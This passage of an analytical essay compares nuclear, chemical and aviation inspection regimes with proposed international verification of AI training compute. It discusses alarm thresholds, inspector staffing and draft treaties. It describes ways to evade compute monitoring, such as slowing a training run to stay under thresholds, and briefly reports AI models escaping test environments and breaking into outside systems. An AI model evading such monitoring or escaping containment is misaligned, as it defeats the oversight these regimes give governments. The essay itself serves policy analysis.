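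Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it has not been able to check. It has lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of seals, cameras and visits that shows where the material is. Even if Iran opened every site, inspectors would have to reconstruct what happened to the material while they could not check it.

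A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum to end it. *US releases official agreement with Iran* (Treene, Liptak and Salem) reproduces the text. The two governments agreed to settle the fate of Iran's enriched uranium through a mechanism they had yet to negotiate. At a minimum, the uranium would be diluted on site "under the supervision of the IAEA". Until a final deal, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was. The memorandum gave no date for the inspectors' return and did not mention visits before the dilution.

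The two sides disagreed about inspections almost immediately. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said this would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Grossi's wish was reasonable, since nobody can supervise the dilution of uranium without access to it, but the text was closer to Iran's reading on timing. American officials told CNN that Iran had made further commitments privately (Treene et al.), but inspectors who are refused entry to a site cannot use a private commitment to prove their right to enter.

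The supervision clause also left out when the inspectors would make their measurements. Matthew Sharp, a former American official, told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that inspectors would want to measure the uranium before Iran diluted it. Otherwise they could not be sure how much Iran had started with. If Iran mixed all 440.9 kilograms, at 60 per cent, with about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium, it would get about 6.1 tonnes at 5 per cent. It could produce the same weight at the same enrichment from only 400 kilograms by using uranium enriched to about 1.1 per cent instead of natural uranium. Inspectors who weighed and tested only the product could miss 41 kilograms, almost enough for one weapon by the IAEA's yardstick. A promise to delete a forbidden AI model would have the same weakness, made worse by the ease of copying, because inspectors who saw an empty disk would not know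 how many copies the company had made.

The memorandum soon collapsed. Fighting resumed in July, and the 60 days for negotiating a final deal ran out on 17 August without a confirmed extension, according to Arab News' *Pakistan-brokered deadline for US-Iran peace deal expires with talks stalled*. Iran announced that it had suspended its commitments. Grossi told the Board in November that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

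Iran has shifted between safety and political reasons for refusing inspections. In September its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. On 29 November the head of its atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks, as Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, citing Grossi, say that there is no technical obstacle. Buried uranium and unexploded bombs are real dangers, but Iran has tied access to a deal or a condemnation, which suggests that safety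 is not its main reason for refusing.

Iran's complaint still has some merit. Two countries bombed sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, and any new inspection would reveal what had survived and where. A government that hosted AI inspectors might similarly fear that attackers would use an accurate list of its data centres to choose targets. A treaty on AI could forbid attacks on declared sites and set a deadline for resuming inspections after an attack. Neither rule would have stopped a war, but the second would have made it harder for the host to set new conditions each month.

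### Referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The IAEA can only ask for access, but the Security Council can punish a refusal by imposing sanctions on all trade with the country or authorising force. Either step requires the agreement of nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from a permanent member.

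After the Board's previous referral of Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and cooperate with the IAEA, then imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not, as the Arms Control Association recounts. The Council suspended the sanctions under the 2015 nuclear deal, and they came back into force in 2025. Russia and China were willing to vote for pressure on Iran in 2006, but in 2026 they joined Iran in declaring that the new referral had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the new referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

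Grossi asked Iran for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October, without success. The same procedure had led to heavy sanctions on Iran in an earlier decade, but this time it led only to a speech because the permanent members had changed their positions. The prospects for enforcing an AI treaty are worse, since the United States and China could each veto action against itself as well as against its friends.

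### Inspections without an accuser

As a partial solution, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an international AI body that would continuously monitor data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that operators supply voluntarily. It would also routinely inspect the largest facilities. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

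In the hypothetical case, a meter reading of 56 megawatts instead of 28 would raise an alarm, and inspectors would set out regardless of the company's connections. Visits would probably also carry less stigma if inspectors answered several alarms a year, mostly harmless, because people would no longer see each visit as an accusation or expect it to uncover a scandal. North Korea's complaint about American intelligence would also have been weaker if the IAEA's suspicion had come from data that all the parties shared.

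False alarms are the obvious difficulty, and their number depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose the body takes one reading a week from each of 200 clusters. Suppose also that readings are normally distributed around the expected value when a cluster has no undeclared training run, and that such a run raises the reading by three standard deviations.

| Alarm threshold above the expected reading | False alarms a year | Chance of an alarm in one week of the undeclared run |
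|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 237 | 84 per cent |
| 3 standard deviations | 14 | 50 per cent |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.3 | 16 per cent |

The lowest threshold would produce more alarms than the inspectors could handle. The highest would have 13 chances to raise an alarm during a 90-day run, and if the readings vary independently, it has about an 89 per cent chance of doing so at least once. But a company could make detection less likely by running the same training at a third of the speed. The reading would then rise by only one standard deviation, and the run would last 39 weeks. The highest threshold would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching it, and the middle one about 59 per cent.

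Fourteen false alarms a year would be manageable, as they would add a third to the 42 random visits calculated earlier. Real readings would be messier, though, because a heatwave raises the cooling load at every data centre in a region for weeks, and a new customer can double a cluster's use overnight. The body could first ask the operator for an explanation and send inspectors only if the answer did not match the records. That would avoid many trips, but it would also warn the company.

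Governments would also argue about the threshold. A state with a large AI industry would want a high one, while its rivals would want a low one for other states. Companies could stay just below a published threshold, but if the body kept it secret, a state that objected to an inspection would claim that the threshold had been changed to justify it. Publishing the threshold and adding some random inspections would reduce both problems.

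The threshold would also have to be kept up to date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, and they leave the calibration of the triggers to later work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. How closely the OPCW inspects a plant depends largely on whether the plant's chemicals are on the Convention's lists, and according to Bertha, the members had amended those lists just once by 2021. They added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, a year after the Salisbury attack, and the change took effect in June 2020. An AI treaty would have to let a technical committee revise the threshold without asking all the member states each time.

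None of this would get inspectors into a site if the host government refused to admit them. The IAEA's Director General can already request a special inspection without an accusation from another state, but North Korea refused such a request in 1993. Iran has gone further and refused ordinary inspections of sites it had declared long ago. A resisting government could also switch off the readings from its data centres, although the international body could treat missing data as a warning sign.

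The automatic trigger is still worth having, because it would prevent governments from ignoring a suspicious case out of politeness or fear. It would work best with the Convention's voting rule, so that an inspection went ahead unless a large majority stopped it. The treaty would also need a penalty for refusing entry that does not depend on the Security Council. It could automatically suspend the state's voting rights, or require the other parties to stop selling it AI chips until it admitted inspectors. The OPCW's members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights, but this did not make Assad comply. A chip ban would hurt most countries far more, but it would have little effect on one that made its own chips.

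## Whether the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Random sampling, seals and special inspections suit the IAEA partly because of what uranium and plutonium are like. An international AI body could borrow these methods only if AI resembles nuclear material in the ways that matter for inspection. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. States can declare the thing that the treaty regulates, and inspectors can measure it.
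2. Inspectors can measure it without learning secrets.
3. Cheating takes longer than the gap between inspections.
4. The inspectorate can hire enough qualified people.

If all four are true, a government that cheats runs a serious risk that inspectors will expose it while other states can still respond.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to understand what was happening in Russia, China and the United States at once, let alone manage it. He preferred to work with the leading companies towards some minimum guarantees.

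### Uranium, chips and software

The first premise has attracted the most criticism. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British research institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can detect. AI is mostly software with many uses, and open-source models make it even harder to contain. They therefore reject IAEA-style verification for AI. They prefer staged releases, as with medicines in the United States, and an international body that gathers evidence, like the UN's climate panel.

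They also wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. That may still be arguable, but AI has since done harm that crosses borders. By October 2026, AI models had escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broken into outside systems. That month, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

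An inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but judging a model's abilities may require an inspector as capable as the model (Rost, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). Tests can miss abilities, and according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), methods for interpreting a model's internal workings do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

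Supporters of the comparison reply that inspectors should measure chips instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes this argument to Mauricio Baker, who concluded from the history of nuclear arms control that verifying AI agreements might be manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that they use training computation as a stand-in for danger, because researchers do not understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly. Miles Brundage, who helped to draw up the scale for AI audits, thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing them.

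Chips emit no radiation that would reveal them. Georgia Tech explains that after North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, other countries could still learn something from satellite images, seismic data and radioactive gases such as xenon. Satellites could also observe a data centre closed to inspectors, but no escaping gas would show what it had trained. Model weights also have no nuclear equivalent, because a thief could make as many copies of them as he liked, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for roughly one bomb.

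Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. But many of the chemicals that OPCW inspectors check also have ordinary industrial uses, and enriched uranium fuels power stations. Uranium's danger depends largely on its quantity and enrichment, which inspectors can measure, but nobody has found comparable measures for an AI model.

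### Krawec's review of the IAEA's tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looks for an equivalent of each, both for developing AI models and for computing power. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She rates each tool's feasibility by how complex it would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could start within about a year.

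Krawec discusses three tools at length and rates the IAEA's Open Source Information System highest. Twice a day, the system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and other material about nuclear activities from the web. Software tags each item by country and likely relevance, and analysts confirm or discard it. She thinks independent researchers could build a similar database of model releases, patents and chip shipments without asking any government or company for permission.

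She gives a middling rating to voluntary reporting, in which states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrates. AI developers already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, and could add known cases of misuse or detailed test results. However, they could stop reporting voluntarily at any time.

The physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a plant, gets a low rating. An AI version would list a data centre's chips, servers, memory and cooling equipment, and the developer would submit it in confidence. Krawec considers the idea sound, but no existing international body could demand the list.

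These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool today, not how well it would detect cheating. A treaty that created an inspectorate would remove the main obstacle to inventories. Voluntary reports are easy to start but would reveal little about a government that wanted to hide something. The tool with the lowest rating may therefore be the most valuable for joint inspections.

Krawec also recommends checking different kinds of information against each other, as the IAEA does, so that a false declaration would have to fit them all.

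### Measuring without learning secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could tell a secret test from an earthquake, but they could also use an inspection as cover for spying. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, for which inspections mattered most.

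*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this episode to explain why the second premise is doubtful for AI. Daley imagines that the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how heavily the company uses them. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites did military work.

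Some weapons are much easier to inspect than others. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and stays where it is, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two.

Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubts about compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other country then use those doubts to demand more access, which makes the first government more fearful. Better analysis software could make this worse, because records that look harmless today might reveal a good deal when analysed with a future AI system. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed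 on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he says this does not show that the method would work against a hostile government.

Nuclear inspectors have to deal with secrets too. The design of the centrifuges at an enrichment plant is sensitive, but the IAEA can learn much of what it needs from the uranium that enters and leaves. Inspectors could similarly count an AI company's chips without exposing its secrets, but what the chips are computing is often secret.

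### Whether inspectors would be in time

The IAEA plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn its nuclear material into a weapon. According to the agency's safeguards glossary, it aims to detect the diversion of fresh plutonium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which the state would first have to enrich further.

For AI, the time needed depends on the size of the data centre. If each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the hypothetical data centre, 40,000 chips need about 72 days to perform 10^26 operations. Inspectors who visited every two months would always catch such a run in progress. With 200,000 chips, the run would take about two weeks and could begin and end between monthly visits. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level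 Governance of AI Compute*. That would take less than a day on 40,000 chips.

Brundage worries that some important changes to an AI system could take only hours, minutes or even seconds. For instance, a company might switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated AI research. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep what negotiators call "breakout time", the interval between deciding to build a bomb and having one, at about a year. Brundage adds that the most dangerous AI activities might still take months, and that nobody knows yet. Daley would require monitoring during training, because inspectors who discover a forbidden run after someone has copied the model are too late to warn anybody.

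The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent for permanent inspectors. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the trucks that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. This worked because missiles had to leave through a gate. Permanent inspectors at a data centre would also need to monitor its network, because model weights can leave through a cable.

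Another way to gain time would be to destroy or switch off all AI chips. A cheat would then have to build chip factories first, which is slow and hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concludes that the extra time does not clearly justify giving up the chips, as long as inspectors can track them and verify their use. That is reasonable for large training runs, but only someone monitoring the model at the time could catch the quick changes Brundage describes.

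### Recruiting and paying inspectors

The number of inspectors an AI body needs depends mainly on whether they visit sites or are stationed at them. The IAEA reported in the early 2020s that it had about 870 safeguards staff, including a core of about 275 inspectors who regularly travelled to sites. They covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

If an AI body made the 58 random visits a year calculated earlier and sent four inspectors for five working days each time, it would need 1,160 person-days, or about 12 inspectors who each spend 100 days a year on site. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock would take about five people per cluster. That would require about 100 inspectors for the 20 largest clusters and 1,000 for all 200, nearly four times the IAEA's core group.

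Offering competitive pay may be harder than recruiting enough inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also have fewer well-paid alternatives in industry than AI engineers do. The OPCW adds to its own difficulty by limiting staff to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people.

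The comparison is a little unfair, because counting chips and checking seals does not require a senior engineer, though evaluating a model might. Even if the body paid all 1,000 inspectors $500,000 a year, the total would be $500 million, which is small compared with the billions of dollars that Brundage expects each of the largest data centres to cost. The states would probably object more to paying an inspector several times as much as a senior diplomat than to the total.

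Inspectors who left would often go to work for the companies they had inspected. A treaty could impose a waiting period, but that would make recruitment harder still. Brundage hopes AI systems could do some of the auditing. Both sides would then have to trust the auditing system, and a government might suspect that a rival had trained it to overlook certain things.

### Who inspects under earlier treaties

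Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked beyond the IAEA, at 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and left inspection to an international institution in 4.9 per cent. In treaties among several countries, institutions provided the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. The researchers say this is because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

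Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The organisation for the nuclear test ban treaty, for example, has 337 monitoring facilities worldwide. The researchers based their proposal for constant monitoring of AI computing on this pattern. They want a new organisation rather than extra duties for the IAEA, and would model it on the OPCW, which has more experience with private industry.

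The researchers also found that only two-party treaties protected satellites and other national means of surveillance. These treaties contained all ten clauses against interfering with such surveillance and all seven bans on concealment. The researchers suggest adding similar protection to an AI treaty among many states. This makes sense because satellite images may be the only evidence of an undeclared data centre.

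The figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026 with about 60 participants, some of them students, and are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. There are only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9 per cent of the two-party ones is four at most, and reclassifying two or three would change the result a great deal. The data also do not show that institutions prefer remote monitoring for its own sake. The test ban treaty relies on it because instruments can detect the shaking from an underground explosion thousands of kilometres away, and a training run produces no such signal. The number of mechanisms is also little evidence of whether they worked, since a challenge inspection is counted even if no state ever requests one.

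*Who watches the watchers*, another comparison of arms control agreements, found that treaties among many states allowed more consultation but gave weaker inspection powers. An AI treaty among many states might therefore gain neutral inspectors but lose some of the access that two rivals would grant each other.

### Detection without enforcement

Some critics accept that inspections work but doubt that anyone will act on the findings. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Wasil draws on case studies he published with colleagues in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). He concludes that the IAEA and the OPCW provide valuable information but depend on powerful states for enforcement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a related point about export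 controls, which states apply and the IAEA does not. An AI body would likewise rely on governments to stop chip sales.

Accounts also differ on how well the IAEA has detected violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the agency as a model for monitoring computing power and credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities. But according to Wasil, Iranian whistleblowers revealed the secret programme, and IAEA inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations. If Wasil is right, the case is better evidence for protecting whistleblowers than for relying on inspectors to find hidden sites.

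Brundage wrote during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, which began even though the IAEA had access and credibility and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions. The American and Israeli governments still seemed to disagree about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors could not easily establish by measuring uranium. He expects similar gaps in AI, where it may be feasible to monitor the ten largest data centres but much harder to monitor the largest hundred or thousand.

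Brundage nevertheless favours an IAEA for AI, because governments share an interest in preventing some dangers and could use an agency that confirms everyone is taking basic precautions. His objection and Wasil's do not refute the nuclear comparison, but they are reasons to think an AI inspectorate would probably share the IAEA's failures as well as its successes.

### How far computing use still indicates danger

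Counting chips and computation answers many of the objections to the first premise, but only if more computation still means more danger. Daley considers computation a defensible measure for now. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, so it can attract attention before the model is finished. But he calls computation a "feasible warning indicator" rather than a measure of what a model can do, and he expects inspectors will have to monitor other things later.

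*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* collects evidence that the measure is already weakening. Developers can make a model more capable without retraining it by letting it compute for longer on each question. Newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, reason well after far less training than their predecessors needed. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models.

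Some of these methods would work less well against an inspectorate than against a regulator who looks only at the models on sale. For example, a developer might train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that falls below the legal limit. Inspectors who counted all the computation at the site would notice the large model's training run. They would also notice chips used to answer questions, since these draw power too. But they would miss a company that downloaded another developer's large model and adapted it on a few hundred chips.

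More efficient training is the more serious problem. Suppose the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability halves every year. If training a model with that ability takes 10^26 operations today, or 145 days on 20,000 chips, three years from now it would take an eighth as many operations. The same data centre could then train it in 18 days, or a site with 2,500 chips could do it in 145. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. A treaty could lower its limit on computation every year, but inspectors would then have many more sites to visit and harmless projects to examine.

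Better equipment may also arrive too late. Chips with secure built-in meters would let inspectors check computation much more reliably, but one estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If work began in 2026, inspectors could start relying on the meters between 2031 and 2034. By then, at the same rate of halving, the dangerous model would need between 1/45 and 1/256 of the original computation.

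If international inspectors leave national regulators to judge the models, foreign governments must take the regulators' word about the models, which are what those governments fear. Nuclear inspectors can more safely leave a state's intentions aside, because a state without enough material cannot build a bomb.

Chip counts would therefore be most useful for the largest training runs over the next few years. An AI body could also inspect how a model is kept. The scientists who wrote in October want developers to keep advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first. Inspectors could verify this by checking cables and network equipment, even if they could not tell how dangerous the model was or how much computation had gone into it.

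## Inspecting companies directly or certifying their regulators

To check how national regulators judge AI models, an international AI body could audit each regulator instead of each company, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does with the states that oversee airlines. It could also accredit private auditors and let companies hire them. Sending its own inspectors, as the IAEA does, is therefore one of three possible roles:

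| Role of the international body | Who inspects the company | What the body examines | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inspectorate | The body's own inspectors, usually with the national regulator | Data centres, chips, logs and sometimes models | Other states can impose sanctions or stop selling chips |
| Jurisdictional certification | The national regulator | The state's AI laws, its regulator's staff and a sample of the regulator's files | The state loses its certificate, and other states restrict trade with it |
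| Accreditation of private auditors | An auditing firm that the company hires | The auditors' competence and independence | The company answers to its own regulator, if the law provides for that |

### Belfield's five phases

Belfield's International AI Agency is a direct inspectorate, but inspection comes last in his plan:

1. National AI institutes test the next generation of models to find out how dangerous they are.
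2. The institutes build up their network and share data, staff and methods. If they agree on the best way to run a test and all apply it at home, they have in effect written an international standard.
3. Governments use the regular AI summits to agree on common safeguards, such as how well a company must protect a model at each level of risk.
4. The agency starts to monitor compliance. It compares what companies publish with what they promised and what outside auditors found, and tries out remote checks such as the cryptographic challenges to chips.
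5. The agency tries out inspections at the largest data centres. Inspectors might examine only a few racks, which they choose at random, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

The institutes' tests and joint exercises already cover much of the first two phases. Belfield does not expect the remaining phases to come quickly, and notes that the IAEA agreed on its model for inspections only 13 years after its founding. An AI agency founded in 2027 that took as long would agree on its model in 2040. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability halved every year until then, it would fall by a factor of about 8,000, and the largest data centres might no longer be the right places to inspect.

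Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to give the agency some enforcement power. Its members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Stockpiling would not help a state for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so few governments would have to agree, and none would have a veto of the kind used in the Security Council.

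Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China. An agency without China could reassure Britain about Japan, but it could not do the far more important job of reassuring the United States about China.

### American and Chinese inspectors in the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would start with the United States and China as parties. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which the data centre in the hypothetical case would reach in about 35 hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval. Before such a run began, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site, check that the code used only approved techniques, and agree in writing. Either country's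 inspectors could refuse. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site.

The treaty would cover every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities. They would then update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The limit is so low that inspectors would have to watch far more than 200 clusters, so the international body could order a state to gather its chips in fewer places. American and Chinese auditors would also work inside some organisations whose research came close to what the treaty forbids.

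A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to carry out a challenge inspection, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the meantime, officials from a treaty member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

The voting rule is much weaker than the Convention's. A challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of an Executive Council, which at first would consist of only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The inspected state would also have to approve the team. The treaty partly makes up for this by placing permanent inspectors at declared sites and encouraging both countries to use their own intelligence services, but neither would have a reliable way to get into an undeclared site in the other.

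The inspectors would also answer to their own governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later paper from the same institute, treats how to staff such a body as mainly a political question and leaves it open. The draft treaty requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. In Iraq, by contrast, Hans Blix's rule was to take intelligence from governments and give them none. The draft's approach makes some sense for two rivals who trust only their own people, as Argentina and Brazil once did. But it would also let either of two foreign governments stop a French or Japanese company's training run, and both would receive the details.

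### Jurisdictional certification

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave oversight of companies to national regulators. To earn a certificate, a state would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them.

They sketch a standard based on three licences. A company would need the first to train and release a model above 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. It would need the second to operate as a developer of large models, and to get it would have to show, among other things, that its systems were secure. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

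Trager and colleagues prefer certifying regulators to inspecting companies directly, mainly because it protects companies' secrets. An inspector who looks closely enough to judge whether an advanced model is safe will probably learn how the company built it, and could take that knowledge to a rival. If the national regulator does the inspection, the secrets stay in the country. A state without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

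Two trade restrictions would put pressure on states to join. Certified states would refuse to import products made at any stage with AI from an uncertified state, and they would stop exporting AI chips and similar inputs to uncertified states. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification. Governments are usually slow to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because each bears some of the cost and hopes that another will act. Under this rule, the punishment would already be in every member's law, and a government that wanted to spare the offender would have to get the law changed. But if a state with a large market left, others might follow, and the restrictions would lose much of their force.

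The import ban would be hard to apply. Customs officers can stop a shipment of gearboxes, but they cannot tell by looking at a gearbox whether its designer used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The export ban looks more promising, because chips have to cross the border.

Many states also have few rules that a certifier could compare with a limit on computation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the rules in these jurisdictions cover similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define the models they regulate, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea add a numerical threshold. A quarter of the instruments apply to a single sector, so in some countries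 the closest equivalent to an AI regulator is a financial supervisor.

Trager and colleagues would let states meet the same standard through different laws. The certifier would then have to judge results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it assesses countries against 11 intended outcomes of their work against money laundering and terrorist financing. Judging results is fairer to states with unusual laws, but it gives them more grounds to dispute the certifier's assessment.

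### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO, a UN agency, sets standards for civil aviation, but national authorities, not ICAO, license pilots and airlines. Other countries let the planes in. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*, the agency uses its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) to monitor whether states meet their obligations to oversee safety.

Before an audit, the state reports on its aviation industry and assesses itself against a long list of questions. ICAO's auditors then visit the national authority, interview officials, and compare the laws with what the authority does. They may also visit an airline or airport to check whether a recorded inspection took place and whether anyone corrected the faults. The state can comment on the draft report. It then submits a plan for fixing the problems, and ICAO follows its progress. ICAO's *9735 USOAP CMA Manual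 3rd Edition* covers these procedures, and ICAO has since issued two more editions.

ICAO's audit questions cover eight elements of oversight, from legislation to the resolution of safety problems, in eight areas such as pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airports, as Alblowi explains in *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. Auditors of an AI regulator could ask whether it may block a model without a minister's consent, whether it has ever done so, and whether it keeps the original test records.

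According to ICAO's *Safety Monitoring*, the average published score for 185 states was only 66.3 per cent in 2018, and 56 of them were below 60 per cent. In ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024*, the score for qualified technical staff was 63.2 per cent. Aviation authorities have had decades to train inspectors, so new AI regulators would probably do worse, especially as they would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

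A global audit programme need not be huge. In the cycle that ended in 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year and required every member to host at least one. It then moved to continuous monitoring, partly to use its resources better. But even an audit of government offices depends on the government's cooperation. In the latest reporting period, states had ten activities postponed, although ICAO had tried to discourage this.

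### What happens to a state that fails

When ICAO finds an immediate danger that a state does not fix, it publishes a warning, and other states decide what to do. ICAO cannot ground an airline itself. China's aviation law, for instance, recognises a foreign state's certificates and licences if that state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards, and the European Union has a similar rule, as Trager and colleagues explain.

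In 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights after ICAO found that the Thai authorities were letting airlines fly without checking them properly. ICAO made its warning public that June. Thailand set up a new regulator, which re-examined the airlines that flew abroad, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The Thai government acted because it wanted its airlines to keep their routes, so foreign inspectors did not have to force their way in.

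States can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials. Similar help would make AI certification more attractive to smaller countries, which might otherwise see it as a way for richer countries to keep them out of the market.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself rather than relying entirely on ICAO. Trager and colleagues expect that leading AI states might do the same, particularly when they know of a danger but do not want to explain how they discovered it. Such assessments would make a certifier's mistakes easier to catch, but a government could also use them to shut out a competitor.

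### Whether the audits make flying safer

There is much better evidence that ICAO runs its audits properly than that the audits prevent accidents. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, part of its work plan for 2021, found the procedures "well-designed and effectively implemented", but ICAO's own oversight office carried out that review. The audit scores measure how well a state oversees aviation rather than how many accidents it has. Even if states with high scores had fewer crashes, that would not prove that the audits had helped, because richer countries tend to have both better regulators and newer aircraft.

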